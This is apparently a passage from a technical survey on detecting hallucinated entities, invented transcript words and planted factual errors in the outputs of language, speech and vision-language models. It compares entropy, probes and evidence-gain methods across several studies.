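CCP's result in *HalluEntity* is surprising because Fadeeva and colleagues had found CCP better than entropy. They tested it on biographies of famous people and scored whole claims instead of single entities. In English, CCP had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71 across four models, against 0.53 to 0.63 for the highest token entropy in the claim. The gap was similar on 100 claims people had labelled by hand (0.78 against 0.69). In a biography of Madonna, CCP flagged a wrong number of awards, while plain probability flagged a correct claim.

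Differences in how the two teams applied CCP may explain part of the gap. Fadeeva and colleagues work with whole words, treat function words as certain, and show the entailment model only the claim that contains the word. When they showed it everything earlier in the sentence, the AUROC fell by more than 0.07. The version in *HalluEntity* scores single tokens, and its description mentions only "the preceding context". This version's AUPRC of 0.25 is clearly above entropy's 0.18, so its highest scores seem to help identify fabrications, even though no threshold balanced precision and recall better than flagging everything.

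The two studies also differ in which model's uncertainty they measure. In *HalluEntity*, 17 other models computed the probability of each token in biographies written by GPT-3.5. Fadeeva and colleagues reject this approach because the text may differ greatly from what the scoring model would have written. Yeh and colleagues defend it with a test on text from three open models, where other models' token log-probabilities correlated with those of the model that wrote it at 0.83 to 0.98. Those correlations cover all tokens, including the many easy ones, and could be weaker for obscure names and dates. *HalluEntity* therefore provides little evidence of how confident GPT-3.5 was when it made these mistakes.

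### Sentence position and entity type

The errors in *HalluEntity* cluster near the ends of sentences. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence are wrong, compared with 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six. Token probability is lowest at the start and rises as the earlier words narrow down the rest, so $-\log p$ raises most of its false alarms early in the sentence and misses more errors late. Focus corrects for this by passing uncertainty forward to later words, so it misses fewer errors at the end but raises more false alarms there.

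In one example sentence, the footballer Fernandinho moves to "Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". The reading model had low confidence in "Fernandinho began" and high confidence in the club and year. Yeh and colleagues treat this as a hallucination that Focus catches. But the best-known player of that name did join Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005, so the label may refer to a namesake. If so, the model's confidence was reasonable, and the error was that the biography described the wrong person.

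Error rates also vary by the type of word. Numbers are wrong 36% of the time and prepositions 12%. Person names are wrong only 13% of the time, probably because the prompt supplied the subject's name. Most other kinds of named entity are wrong more than 30% of the time.

Names also cause many of the false alarms. A correct biography of Taral Hicks lists the films "A Bronx Tale", "Just Cause" and "Belly". Any of the three could come first, so the entropy is high even though every title is correct. Focus flags them because they are names. It also misses many errors in verbs and adverbs, which its keyword filter tends to skip.

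Relevance weighting has trouble with names because it gives little weight to tokens whose deletion barely changes the meaning of the whole text. If a text mentions "Santa Cruz" twice, for example, "Santa" in the second mention gets almost no weight. The method had the lowest false-alarm rate for most types of entity but also the highest miss rate.

### Catching fabricated entities during generation

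*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* scores each model's own text, which avoids the problem of a second model. The researchers had models write long, detailed answers about topics, people, court cases and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or reference and labelled any it could not support as fabricated. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

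Their main detector is a linear probe, which reads the model's activations $h_t$ at a late layer and computes a risk for each token as it appears:

$$r_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and training sets $w$ and $b$. In a wrong phrase like "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so the probe is trained to give at least one high score in a fabricated entity and low scores throughout a supported one. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights. These can change what the model writes, but a penalty during training kept the change very small.

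The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The figures in brackets are the share of wrong entities caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. LongFact has long answers, HealthBench has long answers to medical questions, and TriviaQA has short answers.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 (30%) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.81 (50%) |
| Entropy | 0.71 (30%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.84 (55%) |
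| Semantic entropy, adapted | 0.71 (39%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.81 (55%) |
| Linear probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) |

Entropy is much less useful in long text, while the probes' performance drops less. At a 10% false-alarm rate, though, every detector flags about ten correct entities in an answer with 100 entities and one error.

The probes may owe some of this lead to the labels. They were trained on labels from the same process that graded them, so unlike entropy, they could learn its biases. Claude's labels matched a human's on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate check, Claude found 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged entities. The probes' advantage was smaller on mathematics problems, where there were no entities to label. For Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.85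 on these problems, and the LoRA probe reached 0.88.

Probes need labelled long text to work this well. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long ones, however many examples they had. They don't need access to the model that wrote the text, since a probe on one model found errors in another model's output nearly as well as in its own, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. Such a probe might catch a name that the writing model produced with near-certainty, if the activations it reads reflect better knowledge of the subject. The study does not sort errors by token probability, so it is unknown how many of the extra errors the probes caught were confident fabrications.

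The researchers also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token's risk passed a threshold, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers. The method also targets only fabricated entities. If a model gives a real person's birth date as their wedding date, neither the name nor the date is made up, so the probe has no obvious word to flag.

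## Transcripts of speech and scanned pages

Transcription models produce text from a recording or an image of a page. Anyone can check a doubtful word against the source, but few people check every word, because the model is meant to save them that work.

Speech recognisers make few errors under good conditions but many more under poor ones. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its Whisper model, gives large-v2 a word error rate of 2.5% on clearly recorded audiobooks and 39.9% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Many errors are ordinary mishearings, but some are fluent phrases that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke and colleagues, drew attention to the harm these phrases cause. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), by Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, cites that paper for the point that invented phrases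 can be offensive, stereotyped or factually wrong.

### How Whisper checks its own output

Whisper's encoder turns the audio into a series of vectors, $h$, and its decoder writes the text. In the notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), the decoder gives each token the probability

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, h, c)$$

Here $c$ is a prompt that specifies the language and the task. By default, it also includes Whisper's transcript of the previous stretch of audio. Each word therefore depends on both the recording and the words before it, including any mistakes.

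Whisper computes three values for each segment and compares them with fixed thresholds. The defaults below come from Mintlify's documentation of the `transcribe` function:

- **Average log-probability.** This is the mean log-probability of the segment's tokens. The threshold is −1.0.
- **Compression ratio.** Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives the formula, which divides the length of the text by its length after compression with a standard algorithm. Repetitive text compresses well, so a ratio above 2.4 suggests that the model is stuck repeating a phrase.
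- **No-speech probability.** A value above 0.6 suggests that the segment contains no speech.

Whisper first decodes a segment at temperature zero, keeping the five most probable partial transcripts as it searches. If the average log-probability is too low or the compression ratio too high, it decodes the segment again at a higher temperature, according to SemanticDiff's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*, a copy of a note from Whisper's code history. It raises the temperature in steps of 0.2 until an attempt passes or the temperature reaches 1.0. Whisper's creators, quoted in the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Whisper ASR Model Parameters*, concede that the last attempts are less likely to be stuck in a loop but also less likely to be correct.

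The log-probability threshold is very lenient. An average of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.37, so a segment fails only if the model assigned low probabilities to much of it. OpenAI's *Create transcription* documentation shows a 14-token example, "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day", with an average of −0.286. A single wrong word would push that sentence below the threshold only if its log-probability dropped by 10 nats, making its probability about 22,000 times smaller.

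Confident text can also override the check for silence. SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, a later note from the same code history, explains that Whisper should treat a segment as silent only if the log-probability check has failed too. If a segment of background noise has a no-speech probability of 0.95 but the decoder outputs a sentence with an average log-probability of −0.3, Whisper keeps the sentence. The rule protects quiet speech, but it also lets through confident fabrications even when the no-speech probability is very high.

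Whisper's activations contain a better signal. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, focusing on sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. A linear probe on the decoder's activations distinguished the two groups perfectly at layers 10 to 28, although Whisper transcribed both confidently. These categories were easy to tell apart, however, whereas most invented text in real recordings appears next to real speech.

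### Whisper's checks against human labels

*HALAS* (2026), a dataset from a team that overlaps with Jasiński and colleagues, covers this harder case. Human annotators marked the hallucinations in seven speech recognisers' transcripts of real recordings. All seven hallucinated, often in similar ways, and a few phrases made up much of the invented text.

Jasiński and colleagues use the Whisper large v3 part of the dataset, which contains 3,611 transcripts of speech from Earnings-22, a collection of company earnings calls with varied accents. Annotators found hallucinations in 858 of them (23.8%) and repetition loops in another 18. A hallucination here is fluent text with no basis in the audio, so a mishearing doesn't count.

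The team trained a simple classifier on Whisper's three built-in values and compared it with three other approaches. One uses features of the text, such as speaking rate and perplexity under GPT-2. Another uses a large language model to judge the transcript. The last is a probe, a small recurrent network that takes the decoder's activations at every step as input. Some versions also use the correct transcript, which users don't have.

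| Detector | Sees the correct transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three built-in values | No | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | No | 32.8% |
| Text features | No | 37.7% |
| Probe on decoder activations | No | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Yes | 58.7% |
| Text features | Yes | 62.8% |
| Text features and probe combined | Yes | 68.3% |

The probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on the test data. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.876 and an F1 of 65.5% as test results, but its tables list those figures under cross-validation on the training data. The table of test results has lower numbers, and the conclusion repeats the lower F1, so 0.85 is the safer figure.

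An F1 of 23.6% is lower than flagging every transcript would achieve. The published test scores imply that at least 15% of the test transcripts contain a hallucination, so flagging them all would give an F1 of at least 26%. Jasiński and colleagues conclude that the built-in values can't distinguish hallucinations from ordinary difficulty with the audio.

That conclusion may be a little too strong, because F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. A classifier trained on mostly correct transcripts tends to flag very few. For example, with a recall of 15.5% and a precision of 50%, it would have an F1 of 23.7% even if it ranked transcripts fairly well. The paper reports no AUROC for the built-in values, so we don't know how well they rank transcripts.

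There may also be a selection effect. If the transcripts came from Whisper's standard procedure, Whisper had already used the same values to reject and replace its least confident attempts, so the annotators would have seen mostly hallucinations that passed. The result would then fairly measure what the values add for someone who already uses Whisper, but not how informative they were before that filtering. The three values also include only an average over the segment, not the minimum token probability, which might be better at detecting a single wrong word.

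Simple probes did best in the middle of the decoder, with an AUROC of about 0.82 near layer 15 of 32. They did clearly worse in the last five layers, just before Whisper computes its output probabilities, which may explain why those probabilities are less informative. Averaging the activations over the whole transcript worked better than taking their maximum, so Jasiński and colleagues infer that a hallucination shifts the activations throughout the transcript rather than causing one isolated spike.

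### The insertions that every detector missed

All three main detectors (text features, language model and probe) caught the same 39% of the hallucinations, mostly invented phrases of several words. All three missed another 12%, almost all of them single function words, such as "was" or "The", that nobody had said.

Two of the three detectors were given the correct transcript, so they had enough information to find the extra word. But they couldn't tell an invented "was" from a misheard one, which, as Jasiński and colleagues note, requires the audio. A single extra word also barely changes the similarity between the transcript and the reference.

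Most of these insertions are probably harmless, but an inserted "not" is just as short and can reverse a sentence's meaning. The paper doesn't report results for negations. The probe's recall was 59% on single-word hallucinations of all kinds. Its recall for hallucinations of any length was 75% on recordings longer than eight seconds, where the network had more steps to process.

Results like these depend heavily on human labels. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests an automatic substitute for them on two NVIDIA speech recognisers. Its rule flags mainly transcripts that share no sequence of four words with the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro then classified only 1 of 185 flagged transcripts from one recogniser, and 8 of 116 from the other, as fluent fabrications. In one false alarm, the transcript read "fellow wrestlers also pay tribute to luna", but the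 speaker had said "paid". The wrong word is the fourth of seven, so every four-word sequence includes it and none matches the reference.

Glazer and colleagues use a similar substitute in part of their work. They report that a probe identified hallucinations with 93.4% accuracy, but the probe was separating Whisper's perfect transcripts from those with the highest word error rates. A transcript can have many errors without containing invented text, and leaving out the transcripts in between makes the task easier.

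### Why a plausible word gets a high probability

Glazer and colleagues also tested recordings that contain an unexpected word. They generated 700 spoken sentences, each with a word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote a more likely word instead of the spoken one in 153 sentences (22%). Qwen2-Audio did so in 251 (36%), although it processes the audio with Whisper's encoder. Its decoder is a full language model with about seven billion parameters, so a plausible explanation is that its stronger language prior overrides the audio more often.

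Bayes' rule shows how this produces high confidence. For a candidate word $w$,

$$P(w \mid \text{audio}, \text{context}) \;\propto\; P(\text{audio} \mid w)\cdot P(w \mid \text{context})$$

The last factor is the language prior, the probability the model would give each word without the sound. Whisper doesn't compute the two factors separately, but its final probability should reflect both. Suppose a speaker says "lice", and the sound fits that word five times better than "rice", but the context makes "rice" 500 times more likely. The combined odds are 100 to 1 in favour of "rice", so the wrong word gets a probability of 0.99 and the entropy is only 0.06 nats.

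The 0.99 may also be well calibrated, because perhaps 100 of every 101 such speakers did say "rice". But people often keep a recording because it contains a surprising statement, so rare cases can matter disproportionately.

The same reasoning suggests that confidence should be more useful for some numbers. If nothing in the context favours "fifteen" or "fifty", and the sound fits the wrong one five times better, the wrong number gets a probability of 0.83 and the entropy is 0.45 nats, which a detector has some chance of noticing. If the drug usually comes in 50 mg tablets, the prior favours "fifty", and the decoder is again confident when it wrongly transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty".

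Reducing the decoder's influence would probably not fully solve the problem, because Glazer and colleagues found that contextual bias already appears in the encoder, which is supposed to represent the sound. Losing the audio is not enough to produce fluent fabrication. When Sayed and colleagues disabled parts of their two recognisers, none of the 354 judged outputs was a fluent fabrication. Skipping the last encoder block mostly produced garbled fragments in one model and repetition loops in the other.

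### Invented names on legible pages

Reading a scanned page also involves balancing evidence against expectation. Traditional optical character recognition (OCR) systems recognise letter shapes and encode little information about language. Newer vision-language models take the image as input and generate the text token by token, as a chatbot does.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared both types on 175 images from an archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The images come from microfilm, and many are badly degraded. Researchers use such archives to investigate human rights abuses, so it is especially important to transcribe names correctly.

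The character error rate (CER) is the number of character edits needed to correct a transcript, divided by the number of characters on the page. Qwen 3.6, a vision-language model, had a median CER of 1.72% with reasoning switched on, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional system, and 11.86% for the widely used Tesseract.

The low rates hid errors that change the meaning. Vision-language models replaced people's names with other people's names and countries with other countries, mostly where the text was clearly legible. They also added names to lists, even easily readable ones. In areas with no readable text, most models wrote plausible words despite instructions to write "[ilegible]". Different models wrote different words for the same area, which suggests that the words came from the models' predictions.

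A swapped name barely raises the character error rate (CER). Changing "Pérez" to "Gómez" takes three edits, which is 0.15% of a page with 2,000 characters. A CER of 1.72% on that page could come from eleven such swaps, or from 34 misplaced accents that wouldn't matter to a historian.

The models also corrected the original authors' spelling, but inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelt "avejas" (bees) but left "permamentes" (permanent) unchanged. Such corrections make a transcript easier to read but remove evidence about the document. They also show that the language prior can alter text the model could presumably read.

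Gardella and colleagues describe types of error but don't count them, so their study can't show how often a page has a wrong name. They also don't establish whether these errors come with measurable uncertainty. They tested only models that run locally, so the token probabilities needed to find out should be available. They suggest combining several OCR systems. The text invented for unreadable areas varies, which supports that idea, because comparing two transcripts would reveal the disagreement without any probabilities.

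### Altered letters and dependence on the image

One way to measure the prior's influence is to give a model a clear image of nonsense text, which a faithful reader should copy as it stands. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) did this with Ancient Greek and Arabic. They scrambled either the words or the letters, then rendered the text as page images.

They compared five open-weight vision-language models with two traditional systems, Kraken and Tesseract. The table shows how much the median CER rose, in percentage points, under the most extreme scrambling:

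| What the team scrambled | Traditional systems | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greek word order | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
| Arabic word order | −0.38 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 1.65 |
| Greek letters | 2.8 to 6.1 | 12.6 to 42.5 |
| Arabic letters | 2.5 to 5.7 | 10.6 to 26.2 |

Scrambling the word order made little difference, so the models don't seem to rely much on the rest of the sentence when each word is intact. Scrambling the letters caused far more errors in every vision-language model than in either traditional system. Karamolegkou and colleagues consider this consistent with the models changing nonsense words into real ones, but note that the models may just be bad at reading unfamiliar letter sequences.

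On real scans, vision-language models were also more likely to misread a word as another real word. In Arabic, 45% of their misreadings were real words, compared with 22% for Kraken and 34% for Tesseract, so a spell checker would miss more of their errors.

The team then measured how much each token depended on the image. They fed the model its own transcript and computed the probability of every token twice, with the image and without it:

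$$\mathrm{gain}(t) = \log p(t \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}) - \log p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

Image gain contains information that decoder confidence lacks. Two tokens can both have a probability of 0.95 with the image but depend on it to different degrees. If one has a probability of 0.80 without the image, its gain is 0.17, and the model would probably have written it whatever the page showed. If the other has a probability of 0.001 without the image, its gain is 6.9, and the image accounts for nearly all of its probability. Researchers can make the same comparison in question answering by withholding the source document.

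The analysis covers three models. These are the median gains for correct tokens, for errors that change only an accent or spelling variant, and for errors that produce a different word:

| Script and model | Correct | Accent or variant | Different word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Greek, olmOCR-2-7B | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.17 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 1.30 | 1.97 |
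| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | 3.88 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Arabic, olmOCR-2-7B | 4.43 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.12 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

Only olmOCR's Greek errors are clearly consistent with a model ignoring the page. The image raised the probability of the wrong word by just 19% (a gain of 0.17). For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image made the wrong Greek word about seven times more likely, so the model used the image but misread it. Comparisons within the same page confirmed this difference between the two models. The Arabic figures are only descriptive.

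Low image gain would be an unreliable warning sign on its own, so a useful detector would probably have to combine it with other signals. In Greek, correct tokens have a low gain too, because the earlier text often makes the next token easy to predict. With either Qwen model, a detector that flags low gain would tend to rank the typical wrong Greek word as safer than the typical correct token. In Arabic, it would rank the two correctly for all three models. Karamolegkou and colleagues don't report an AUROC for image gain.

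Using the image-free probabilities to correct the output gave equally mixed results. The M3ID method, which favours tokens that the image makes more likely, lowered the median CER of the two Qwen models by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic.

### Declining to answer when the text is unclear

A system that reads signs or labels can avoid some errors by declining to answer. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, give the example of a model that misreads "50 mph" as "60 mph". They tested whether decoder confidence or a probe better indicates when the model should abstain.

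They asked two vision-language models questions about text in images and videos, drawn from four datasets. Abstention accuracy is the share of correct decisions, which means answering when the answer is right and abstaining when it is wrong. The token probability score ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. Here are the averages over the datasets:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
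| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Stated confidence | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Model trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Probes on activations | 0.750 | 0.727 |

The row for probes combines the votes of five small classifiers, each trained on a different layer. Together they beat token probability by seven or eight points, but the best alternative by only one to three. As in Whisper, the most useful layers were generally in the middle of the model.

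These scores are less impressive than they look, because Qwen was wrong so often that a system that never answered would have an abstention accuracy of about 0.55. Token probability adds about 0.12 to that. On the videos, token probability adds about 0.05 and the probes add about 0.10.

Inviting Qwen to say "I don't know" had no visible effect, because it still answered almost every question. On Kim and colleagues' short factual questions, however, the same invitation drew expressions of doubt on a third of the wrong answers. A model may be better at reporting when it doesn't know a fact than when it can't read a sign.

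Agreement between samples is hard to measure for numbers. Semantic entropy depends on judging whether samples mean the same thing, but Yao and colleagues argue that reading requires exact characters, so they compared the samples character by character. However, "50 mph" and "60 mph" share five of six characters. If the model answers "60 mph" and three of five samples have "50 mph", the agreement is still 0.90, while an exact match on the number would give 0.40.

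Probes are also sensitive to their training data. Probes trained on OCRBench v2, which covers the widest range of tasks, averaged 0.668 on the other three datasets with Qwen, compared with 0.631 for agreement between samples. Probes trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, which covers charts, maps and web pages, averaged 0.537, compared with 0.680 for agreement between samples. The SEED-Bench-2-Plus probes did worse than never answering on two of the other three datasets.

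Yao and colleagues also tested the probes on artificial causes of uncertainty by covering the text, adding noise to the image, asking about text that wasn't there, or starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Abstention accuracy averaged 0.825. All four changes remove evidence or introduce doubt, whereas most of the swapped names in the Uruguayan archive were on legible parts of the page. A probe that has learned to detect poor evidence may not react to those errors.

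## Planted errors in financial, medical and translated text

Finding enough natural errors to test a detector is slow because, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), they are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to annotate. Many researchers therefore start from correct text and change a name, number or direction themselves, or ask a model to do it. They then know where each error is and can produce as many errors of a given type, such as negation flips, as they need.

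In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers build such test sets, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that a detector that scores well on planted errors may not score well on natural ones. They also describe a middle category, in which the model makes its own mistakes under conditions that encourage them. Farquhar and colleagues created such conditions by withholding the passages that contained the answers. The distinction between planted errors and the model's own is especially important for decoder confidence, because the tested model never wrote the planted words.

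### Altered answers about company filings

*Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) tested a method called ECLIPSE on 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls. Each question comes with a correct answer, a planted wrong answer and a passage that contains the correct one. About 35% of the planted answers have a wrong number, such as revenue of $94.2 billion where the passage has $81.8 billion. Another 25% name the wrong company or executive, 25% reverse a direction ("increased" for "decreased"), and 15% add a fact that the passage doesn't contain.

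ECLIPSE feeds seven features into a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of error. With log-probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, ECLIPSE had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy alone.

The main feature is the evidence gain, which measures how much the passage raises the log-probability of the answer:

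$$\Delta L = \log p(A \mid Q, E) - \log p(A \mid Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $E$ the passage and $A$ the answer. Image gain is the same comparison with a scanned page in place of the passage. These invented probabilities show how it works:

| Answer | Probability without the passage | Probability with the passage | Evidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$81.8 billion" (correct) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 4.55 |
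| Correct, but oddly worded | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| "$94.2 billion" (planted) | 0.01 | 0.001 | −2.30 |
| Last year's revenue, copied by mistake | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.50 |

The oddly worded answer has a low probability even with the passage, so a plain confidence score might flag it. Taking the difference between the scores with and without the passage removes most of the effect of the wording. The planted figure still stands out because the passage makes it less likely.

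The last row assumes a different passage, with a confusing table from which the model copies the figure for the wrong year. Because that figure is in the passage, the gain is nearly the same as for a correct answer. Evidence gain detects answers that aren't based on the passage, but it can miss answers based on a misreading of it. *LUMINA* (2025) proposes a related score that compares the model's whole next-token distribution given the original passage with its distribution given random documents instead. The score assumes that the original passage is relevant, correct and sufficient.

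Another feature multiplies the gain by a penalty for contradicting the passage. The penalty is 1 if no fact in the answer contradicts the passage, 0.5 if some do and 0 if all do. Singha acknowledges that this closely matches how he created and labelled the errors, so it may inflate the result. The penalty also makes the planted answer look less suspicious, because multiplying its gain of −2.30 by 0 raises it to 0.

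The 92% in the paper's full title is the reduction in error rate when each method accepts only the 30% of answers it rates safest. The error rate was 3.3% for ECLIPSE and 43.3% for semantic entropy, or 2 and 26 planted answers out of 60. Picking 60 answers at random would give about 30 planted ones, so semantic entropy, the baseline, was close to guessing.

### Why semantic entropy scored 0.50

Singha computed semantic entropy from ten answers that the model gave to each question, with the passage supplied. The calculation uses neither the planted answer nor the correct one, so both answers to a question get the same entropy, apart from random variation if Singha drew new samples for each. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.50 whatever the model does, and he reports 0.501.

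*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, $U(x)$, which depends only on the input $x$, from confidence, $C(x, s)$, which also depends on the particular answer $s$. An uncertainty score can identify questions a model is likely to get wrong, but it can't rank two answers to the same question.

Singha's result therefore doesn't show how well semantic entropy detects a model's own errors in financial text. In his captions, he describes the planted answers as having higher entropy than the correct ones, but a consistent difference would have raised the AUROC above 0.50.

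The other features must depend on the supplied answer, or ECLIPSE would have scored 0.50 too. Yet Singha's formula defines $A$ as the model's top answer, and he doesn't explain how he obtained GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities for text it hadn't written, which anyone trying to reproduce the 0.89 would need to know. According to FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, the standard OpenAI chat interface returns log-probabilities only for generated tokens. CAPPr, a library that scores supplied answers, can't use the related gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, according to its documentation.

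Singha also found that a higher maximum token probability predicted *more* risk, with a weight of +0.80. He links this to models being confidently wrong and advises treating raw confidence as a risk factor. The evidence for that advice is weak because the model didn't choose the planted words, so its confidence in them doesn't show that it is confident in its own mistakes. The maximum can also come from a predictable token, such as a comma, that has nothing to do with the error.

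The weight is also hard to interpret on its own because several features are calculated from the same two log-probabilities. One is the log-probability with the passage divided by the log-probability without it. In the example above, this ratio is 0.01 for the correct figure and 1.5 for the planted one, so a higher ratio should mean more risk, but its fitted weight is negative (−1.76). When features overlap this much, one weight can have the wrong sign even though the combined score still detects errors. Singha reports no AUROC for maximum token probability alone, which would have been a better test of his claim.

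### One wrong word in a medical answer

Planted errors can also be too easy to recognise by style. In MedHallu, an earlier medical dataset, people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the false ones. Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *MEDFABRIC* that a classifier using only words and word pairs could tell the two apart with 88% accuracy. Such a dataset would probably distort confidence scores too, because language models tend to assign higher probability to text by other models than to text by people.

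MedFabric, their replacement, contains 646 pairs of answers to medical research questions. GPT-4o produced them in three stages:

1. **Rewrite.** GPT-4o puts the human-written correct answer into its own style without changing the meaning.
2. **Alter.** Given the source passage and the rewritten answer, it changes one fact, usually with a word-level edit.
3. **Filter.** An automatic check rejects altered answers whose wording has drifted too far from the correct one. GPT-4o then compares each remaining pair, and the altered answer stays only if GPT-4o wrongly prefers it.

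The median ROUGE-L between the two answers in a pair is 0.95. One pair differs only in whether mortality was higher in people "with" or "without" head injuries. The same classifier scored 31% on MedFabric, below the 50% expected by chance, probably because the training data often included the other answer from the same pair, which was nearly identical but had the opposite label.

Three annotators with biomedical training checked 120 pairs. After the team resolved disagreements using the full source documents, 85.8% of the sampled fabrications contained a factual error. Most of the rest were additions that the source neither supported nor contradicted. If the sample is representative, roughly 90 of the 646 planted errors are doubtful.

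Kwok and colleagues also report how often one detector, which had access to evidence, caught each type:

| Type of change | Share of fabrications | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Entity or medical term | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| Number or dose | 30.5% | 76.5% |
| Negation | 10.7% | 58.8% |
| Direction or comparison | 2.6% | 82.4% |
| Added unsupported clause | 2.0% | 66.7% |

They suggest that errors in numbers are easier to detect because a dose either appears in the passage or doesn't, while a negation flip leaves all the content words in place. The gap between numbers and negations is probably real, but the gap between negations and entities could be chance, since there are only about 70 negation flips. The figure for directions comes from at most 17 cases. The number of changed tokens had almost no correlation with whether the detector caught the error.

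### The effect of supplying the right passage

Kwok and colleagues gave two models one answer at a time, with varying evidence, and asked whether the answer was correct or fabricated. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for fabricated ones. On this balanced set, random guessing scores about 50, and giving every answer the same label scores 33.

| Evidence supplied | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4o |
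|---|---|---|
| The correct passage | 71.1 | 91.3 |
| The passage a simple search found | 68.2 | 89.5 |
| None | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| A wrong passage | 35.0 | 47.2 |

With the correct passage, the task is mostly a comparison of two texts. GPT-4o used that passage to create the error, so the passage usually shows whether the altered word is right. Without it, detection requires knowledge of the medical finding itself. A real system has to search for the passage and may find the wrong one. The search here found the right passage 93% to 97% of the time, but this was easy because each question came from a single matching abstract.

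Kwok and colleagues conclude that the models trust a wrong passage and that it misleads them. Qwen may simply have called nearly every answer a fabrication, since its 35.0 is close to the 33 for giving every answer the same label. That would be a reasonable response to a passage that supports neither answer.

The three annotators saw a retrieved snippet and both answers with the differences highlighted, but did little better than chance at picking the fabricated answer, with a macro F1 of 53.3. Kwok and colleagues explain that the snippet often lacked the decisive fact. This explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 89.5 on retrieved passages, unless GPT-4o saw more of the source than the annotators did.

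ECLIPSE also had the right passage for every question. If its search had instead returned last year's filing, in which revenue was $94.2 billion, the two gains in the example would swap, to 4.55 for the wrong figure and −2.30 for the correct one.

The MedFabric results don't cover token entropy or mean log-probability. They show that single-word errors are hard to find by reading, but not how well decoder confidence would detect them. Recovering GPT-4o's probabilities from when it wrote the errors wouldn't help, because it was following an instruction to write something false and may have given the false words high probability.

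### Five ways to corrupt a translation

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, did test log-probability on planted errors. They started from correct English translations of Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, and corrupted the English in five ways:

- **Entity swap.** Replace a name, place or date with another of the same kind.
- **Semantic drift.** Replace a word with its opposite.
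- **Dependency swap.** Exchange subject and object, so that "The manager contacted the client" becomes "The client contacted the manager".
- **Numeric distortion.** Raise or lower a whole number, or add a digit to it.
- **High-temperature sampling.** Run the English sentence through NLLB, a translation model, with settings that make unlikely words more likely.

About 43% of the corrupted sentences combine more than one method, so many contain several errors.

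High-temperature sampling often yields a harmless paraphrase, so Obeysekara and Jayatilleke kept an output only if its BERTScore against the original was below 0.92. They chose the cut-off by reading examples between 0.88 and 0.94. Below 0.92 the meaning had mostly changed, while above it real errors were mixed with close paraphrases. The filter kept 36% of the outputs.

A cut-off like this removes the errors closest to the correct wording. If the two teams' scores are comparable, it would have excluded the false release date for *Romancing the Stone*, which had a BERTScore of 0.926. The entity, antonym and number methods have no such limit, so the dataset still contains close errors, but a program chose them.

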